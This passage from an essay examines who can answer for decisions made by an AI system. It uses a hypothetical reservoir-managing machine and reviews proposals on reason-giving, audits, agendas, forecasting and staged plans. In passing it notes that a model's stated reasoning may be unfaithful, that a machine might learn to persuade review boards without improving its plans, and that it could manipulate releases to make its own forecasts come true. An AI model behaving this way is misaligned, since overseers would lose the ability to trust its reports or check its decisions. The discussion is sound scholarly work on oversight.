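They also assume that the decision concerns one person's file. The farmer who lost her crop may have no file, because the machine was managing a river and never assessed her. Article 86 would probably not help her either. It excludes safety components in the water supply, and a reservoir machine that is not a safety component is probably not on the Act's list. She may have a moral right to an explanation, but her best legal route would be to challenge the river authority's decision, as the insurers challenged the safety agency's.

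### New proposals for harder cases

When nobody can explain each decision, officials could explain the system and let people challenge its results. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes that they publish stable principles stating what the system is meant to do and what it will not do, send a short, plain-language letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a review of the decision. The river authority's principles might put drinking water before irrigation and irrigation before boating. The farmer's letter could say that a low lake and a dry forecast had put the towns' supply at risk, and she could ask an impartial reviewer to reconsider the decision by a fixed date.

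Abiri seeks legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that people believe those in power exercise it rightfully. This belief can be too easy to produce. Abiri cites research in China, where the outward forms of law made people more accepting even of online censorship, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and hold consultations that change nothing. The second look is meant to prevent this, but a reviewer who reads the same principles and reruns the same machine will nearly always confirm the release, so the reviewer needs an independent way to find mistakes.

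The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a more technical approach. Its companion report covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. One of its ten principles is legibility, which means that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did (auditability) and that operators, users and affected outsiders can also understand its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. One proposed format combines a summary of the plan, a record of each tool's inputs and outputs, and signs of whether the agent complied with policy. Operators would also alert people to important decisions as they happened.

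This would work well for an agent that books travel, because anyone could follow the steps once they were written out. But the principle assumes that an understandable account exists. If none does, the summary of the plan is another simplified explanation and can mislead in the same ways. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful. Alerts could become a problem too, because people who receive many approval requests start to approve them without looking, and a board that had to confirm 360 monthly releases might well do the same.

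Others see the law's practice of giving reasons as a template. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that the law already governs agencies, companies and trustees who know more than the people they serve and whom nobody can supervise all the time. Requiring them to give reasons partly makes up for these gaps in knowledge and supervision. They suggest that a duty to give legally valid justifications could similarly constrain AI systems that humans cannot understand. Under such a duty, the reservoir machine might have to cite a statutory ground for every release and show that no exception applied.

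The comparison with a trustee is imperfect because a judge can usually follow a trustee's reasoning with enough effort, and a trustee caught giving false reasons may lose her position and reputation. A machine faces no such penalties, and it may be able to produce a valid justification for whatever it has already chosen. Kolt and colleagues concede that current methods of explaining AI often fail to identify the real reasons for its outputs. Caputo, one of the two lead authors, is more critical in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, which argues against making agencies translate AI outputs into conventional reasons because this would encourage them to rationalise decisions afterwards and would not establish that the system worked properly.

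Caputo would have courts rely on audits instead. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and changes, and naming the officials responsible. The agency would also have to explain how it chose any settings that involve value judgements. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency met a defined auditing standard, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw. The agency would have to give public notice of any change to the model that significantly altered its results or the factors behind them.

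The notice requirement would partly solve the problem of reasons that do not bind. It would cover an update that made the machine give less weight to fish, but not an unaltered machine whose weights shift with the weather and crop prices by design.

A more speculative part of the proposal is to inspect the model's internal activity. If researchers learn to do this reliably, auditors could check whether a system had considered a particular objection or relied on a forbidden factor, and courts could depend less on written reasons. Caputo accepts that the methods are immature and would not entirely replace existing review, partly because public procedures also let people participate.

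Even a perfect understanding of the network could show only how heavily it weighted irrigation, not whether that weighting was fair to the farmers.

The audits might also cost too much. Caputo admits that the plan works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, the dossier would just add to American agencies' already heavy paperwork. One recent revision of an air pollution standard changed a single number, yet it took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and included a 200-page preamble.

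Even if the audits were affordable and found that the reservoir machine made good decisions in 97% of simulated months, the farmer would not know whether the March decision that affected her was a bad one.

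## Who can answer for a decision whose results take decades?

The farmer still wants to know about March, and the obvious place to ask is the machine that made the decision.

### Can the machine answer?

An AI system can do much of what a forum asks of an official, such as stating reasons, replying to objections and rerunning the decision with different facts. Most of the models that Henselmans and colleagues questioned defended their verdicts competently. It is less clear whether a system's answers can lead to any consequences. Kun argues that the threat of a sanction makes an actor take part in the questioning, accept the judgement and change its behaviour. In Kun's model, the process should end with an update to the AI system.

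The party that faces the sanction can be different from the system that gets updated. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants, and agreed to give it 30 days to fix any problem before they published their findings. The prospect of bad publicity put pressure on the company, while any fix would have changed its software.

Likewise, if a board condemned the March release on the river, engineers could retrain the machine, and that might be all the farmer needs for next year. But officials also adjust their conduct before anyone judges them, because they expect to lose something if a forum disapproves. A machine would do this only if its training had made it respond to disapproval, and it might then learn to win boards over without improving its plans.

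Even if engineers programmed the machine to keep its later decisions consistent with a reason it had given, they could remove that rule later, and the region would probably replace the machine several times over 30 years. Each new machine would have to follow the old one's reason only if somebody in office decided that it should.

Coeckelbergh assumes that machines cannot be responsible because they lack free will and awareness, and leaves open whether that is a deep fact about them or a social convention. A reader can reject this assumption and still accept Coeckelbergh's other claim, that decision-makers owe reasons to the people they affect, or to someone who asks on their behalf. The farmer needs an answer from someone who can compensate her and has something to lose by breaking a promise. The region could give the machine a compensation fund, but it is hard to see what the machine would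 lose. Even if machines one day have interests that a forum could threaten, whoever decided to let this one run the river will also have to answer.

### What the people in charge can defend

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026) places the duty to answer on the principal, the person who gives the machine its task. In its main example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would gain nothing by delegating if she approved every action, but she would miss much of what she cares about if she looked only at overall patterns.

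She therefore writes an agenda before the agent starts. It states what the agent should pursue, what it may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and revises the agenda. By looking at all the meetings it declined together, she might discover a pattern she couldn't have seen in any single refusal: the agent had a good reason each time, but most of the refusals went to students, who tend to ask at short notice.

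The minister could write a similar agenda for the reservoir. It might list the twelve objectives, put drinking water first, set a minimum lake level, and require the machine to consult her before any release likely to make a farm lose its whole crop. The farmer could ask her to defend every item, and she could do so without following the 30-year calculation.

On this account, the minister must answer even if she did nothing wrong. David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adopts the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The minister could not have foreseen the loss in March, but she could have guarded against losses of that kind when she wrote the agenda.

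The supplier of the machine may have to answer too, depending on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example on the river | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was inadequate | It never mentioned small farms | The minister |
| Nobody inspected the results properly | Farms lost out for three years and no one looked | The minister |
| The machine could not represent the agenda | It turned "avoid ruining farms" into a limit on average losses | The supplier |
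| The machine did not follow the agenda | It let the lake fall below the minimum | The supplier |
| Nothing, but harm occurred anyway | A freak drought destroyed a crop | The minister, without blame |

If both parties contributed to a loss, each must answer for it fully, because one's responsibility does not reduce the other's. The account implies that the principal should not yet use a system if none available can follow such an agenda in a form she can inspect.

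Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person should make each important decision, with the machine only recommending, and that this person needs the machine's reasons. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert puts April among the three best applicants for a job, but the company's software does not. The software may be biased against Black women, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does will be arbitrary. If he follows a biased recommendation, he is not to blame for discriminating, because he was in no position to know he was doing so.

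Herbert would learn from a reason explanation which facts the software counted for and against April, how much weight it gave them, and which facts cancelled or weakened others. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. If Herbert is told only that the software would have recommended her without the bribe, he can't tell whether it gave her degree less weight, treated the bribe as evidence against her integrity, or both. He might agree with one of these reasons and reject the other.

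An engineer who had to approve the reservoir's monthly releases would be in Herbert's position whenever she disagreed with the machine. A reason explanation would help her if the disagreement depended on one fact, such as a forecast she had not seen. It would help much less if the machine ordered a low release for the sake of dozens of later steps. Baum and colleagues accept that some machine reasoning may be too complex for people to grasp. They suggest approximating it with a simpler model, though this has the weaknesses of any simplified explanation. They also accept that it may be permissible to leave nobody responsible when an automatic system is much better than people and there is no time to hand over control, as in some driving emergencies. That exception doesn't cover the engineer, who has weeks to consider a March release.

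### Tradeoffs that nobody foresaw

The minister may be able to defend all twelve objectives but not how the machine traded them off against each other. Suppose that in year 8 a drought coincides with a disease among the salmon, and the machine gives up a third of the irrigation water to flush the lake. The agenda mentions irrigation and fish but not this situation. If the minister replies that both objectives are legitimate, she hasn't explained to the farmers why protecting the salmon justified taking that much of their water.

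The best reply is that an agenda need not be complete, because inspecting the machine's decisions reveals the cases it left undecided. When the minister looks at what the machine did in year 8, she may have a definite view about how much irrigation the salmon were worth, which she can write down, or she may be unsure, and the farmers can argue for their own view. Either way, the agenda will cover the next such drought better. She could also require the machine to consult her whenever conditions differ greatly from any in its records, and test draft agendas in a simulator, which might reveal the problem before it happens.

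This is a good answer for later droughts. For year 8 itself, the minister can justify the tradeoff only if she examines and endorses it. Otherwise she can at most offer the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the case. She also learns from inspection much more slowly than the research head, who sees many refusals in a week, where a mistake usually means that someone misses a meeting. A drought combined with a fish disease may happen once in a generation. By year 9 the minister can see how much water the farms lost and how many salmon survived, but not the effects that the machine predicted for year 25.

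### What thirty years does to an answer

Coeckelbergh worries about systems, such as those used in high-frequency trading, that act so fast that it is always too late to ask "Why?" With a 30-year plan, it can be too late because the people who could have answered have gone. If ministers serve four years each, seven or eight will hold the post before the plan ends.

On the strict view, the minister who approved the plan remains answerable after she leaves, because she had the chance to take precautions. But a board can't dismiss someone who has retired, and a minister who knows this has less reason to worry about year 25. The board can dismiss her successor, but he had no part in the original choice. If the records are good, he can explain what she knew and intended, but he can justify the plan only if he has his own reasons to think it right. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* does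 not settle such cases, because it deals with a single principal and leaves institutions for later work.

A long delay also leaves no track record to rely on. A machine that makes its first 30-year plan in 2026 will have one complete result in 2056, from one river and one sequence of weather, and by then the machine will probably be obsolete. Correction can be slow even when results arrive every year. Houston's school district used a secret program to rate teachers from their pupils' test scores, and Kun reports that the teachers took about a decade to win in court and end its use there.

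Early results are hard to interpret because losses may be part of a sound plan. Suppose a board thinks a plan has an even chance of being sound. Sound plans often begin with five poor harvests, because they fill the lake before using it, and say this happens 40% of the time. Unsound plans begin that way 60% of the time. After five poor harvests, the chance that the plan is unsound is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

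Five years of losses have therefore raised the board's suspicion only from 50% to 60%. The minister can truthfully say that the losses are consistent with success, but she could say the same if the plan were failing.

### How well people forecast decades ahead

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found hardly any studies of the accuracy of forecasts made more than 25 years ahead. One of the few covered technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computing and communication were correct, but in every other field, fewer than about half were.

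*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts.

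Scores over such long periods depend partly on luck. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that the samples were small, the measures of expertise crude and the forecasters rushed. The study gives some reason to think that people can forecast certain things 25 years ahead, but not that they could forecast the results of a whole river plan. Those results depend on slow processes such as silt building up behind the dam, but also on crop prices and politics.

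People also tend to underestimate how risks add up over time. If an event has the same probability f every year, and each year is independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 39% chance of happening at least once in 50 years. A board that kept thinking of it as a 1% risk might cut the flood defences to save money.

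Discussion may not settle disagreements about the distant future either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and skilled generalist forecasters discuss long-run threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side changed the other's views much. A board that questioned rival experts about year 25 might hear good arguments from both sides and still not know whom to believe.

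### Trusting a reliable process

If nobody can follow a plan or wait for its results, people might still have grounds to trust the process that produced it. Durán (2025) defends this approach in *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms*. According to computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. She doesn't need to know anything about its inner workings.

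*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes this as a frequentist view, which defines reliability by how often an algorithm has been right. But Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity, meaning that the algorithm would usually be right over a suitable range of cases. This definition suits long-range decisions better, because a machine can have a propensity without a record. Evidence of that propensity comes from technical tests, the scientific theories and expert judgement built into the system, and the system's acceptance by a competent research community. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, since the laws of optics explain how they work and trained observers can check what others report seeing.

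High accuracy alone does not justify believing a machine's output. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it was correct about 95% of the time. The network also passed several technical checks, but Durán argues that the scientists still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because facial features are no basis for such a belief.

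The reservoir machine would do better on its forecasts, because hydrologists understand rivers and can compare its predictions with past floods. But evidence that the machine reliably follows the chosen weights, like a computer-checked proof, cannot show that the weights are fair.

Reliability is also a poor answer to a complaint about one decision. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines the world's best heart surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. A nurse asks why, and someone replies that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it. The farmer would get much the same reply if she asked about March. If the region defended the machine's decisions only by citing its reliability, she would lose her chance to expose its occasional mistakes.

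### Recording forecasts in advance

The authority could make early losses more informative by publishing the machine's forecasts before the plan begins. Suppose it forecasts five years of poor harvests but a lake at least 80% full by the end. Suppose also that sound plans reach such a mark 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. If the harvests and the lake are separate pieces of evidence, a board that was 60% sure the plan was unsound should become 91% sure if the lake misses the mark and only 33% sure if it reaches it. After a miss, the minister would have to explain a specific failure and could no longer just ask for patience.

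But the machine controls the releases, so it could hold back water just to make its forecast come true. The board should therefore also score forecasts of things the machine can't influence, such as rainfall and the demand for water. Nobody can score a forecast of what a rejected plan would have achieved. Good forecasts for year 5 also don't show that those for year 25 are good, although results from Tetlock and colleagues suggest that early skill may give some indication of later skill.

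Forecasts also have to remain checkable. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score, and that a figure that a government measures reliably today may not be reliable decades later. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check because demographers still count people (there were about 6.1 billion). A forecast that the wetlands will be "healthy" in 2050 is hard to check because "healthy" is too vague.

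Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance on bets that will test their views. The farmers and the authority could likewise agree beforehand which results would count against the plan. The region would have to pay for the same measurements for 30 years. The approach is also politically risky, because a minister who publishes a forecast of five poor harvests may never get her plan adopted, even if it is the best one.

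### Plans in stages

The region could also approve the plan for five years at a time. At each review, whoever was in office would decide whether to continue and would have to defend that decision on the evidence available by then, even if they had no part in the original choice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* recommends reviews at several intervals, with the frequent ones supplying evidence for the rarer and broader ones. Fixed dates would also mean that the farmers didn't have to win a court case before anyone looked at the machine again.

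However, a review can do harm if it stops a plan halfway, as the veto of planner A's second release did. That plan earned 3 if the board let it finish and 1.5 if it did not, against a safe 2 for never starting it. If p is the chance that the board lets it finish, starting the better plan is worthwhile only when

3p + 1.5(1 − p) ≥ 2, so p ≥ 1/3

A 30-year plan reviewed every five years faces five reviews, and if it has an 80% chance of passing each, it has only a 33% chance of running to the end. A machine that took this into account would tend to favour plans that produce results early, and the region might never get a plan that needs 20 years to succeed. Announcing in advance which results would stop the plan would reduce this problem, because reviewers would be less likely to cancel a sound plan just because the mood had changed.

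Later boards also inherit what earlier ones have done. By year 25 the dam has its new gates and the farmers have planted for the expected water, so the official in charge may have only poor options left. He can answer for choosing the best of them, but not for the lack of better ones.

### Decisions that can be undone

Reviews are more useful when the decision can still be changed. A region can choose measures that are reversible, but these often cost more. Suppose a permanent flood wall costs $100 million and a movable barrier $130 million. If forecasts change, replacing the wall would cost another $200 million and adjusting the barrier $40 million. The barrier costs $30 million more at first and saves $160 million if forecasts change, so it is cheaper on average only if the chance of a change is above 30/160, or about 19%. Somebody still has to estimate that chance decades ahead, even though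 reversible measures are meant to reduce the need for such forecasts.

A reversible policy can have permanent effects. The machine can raise its releases again after three dry years, but a farm that has closed may not reopen and a lost salmon run may not return. Waiting for better evidence can also do permanent harm, since a flood may destroy a town in the meantime. If the authority lets its own engineers go, it will struggle to return to human management, even though nobody decided to make the machine permanent.

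### Keeping machines out of decisions that need explaining

Robbins would avoid much of the problem by not using machine learning for decisions that require an explanation. In his view, the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it. He argues that people can use an explanation to check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

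Robbins would still use machine learning where an explanation isn't needed. One system listens to emergency calls and detects cardiac arrest 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators. He thinks people should judge it by its accuracy, because it only alerts the operator, and a missed case would usually have gone no better without it. On the river, machines could similarly look for leaks in the dam or warn engineers of storms.

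People can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to act on them, and the dilemma doesn't account for this. The region already knows its twelve objectives, but it still can't work out which releases would serve them best over 30 years. A learning machine may be useful for that even if everyone agrees on what should count. Robbins could reply that people could then check only the list of considerations, not how the machine combined them. That is true and a reason for caution, but a ban could deprive the region of useful help in choosing releases.

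Under Robbins's rule, the region would have to manage the reservoir with a simpler program in which an engineer had written every rule and could defend it. The farmer would get a full explanation of the March release, but she might get less water over the years, and a town downstream might flood more often. The region would lose whatever advantage the machine's plan has, and only simulations can estimate that advantage before the plan has run.
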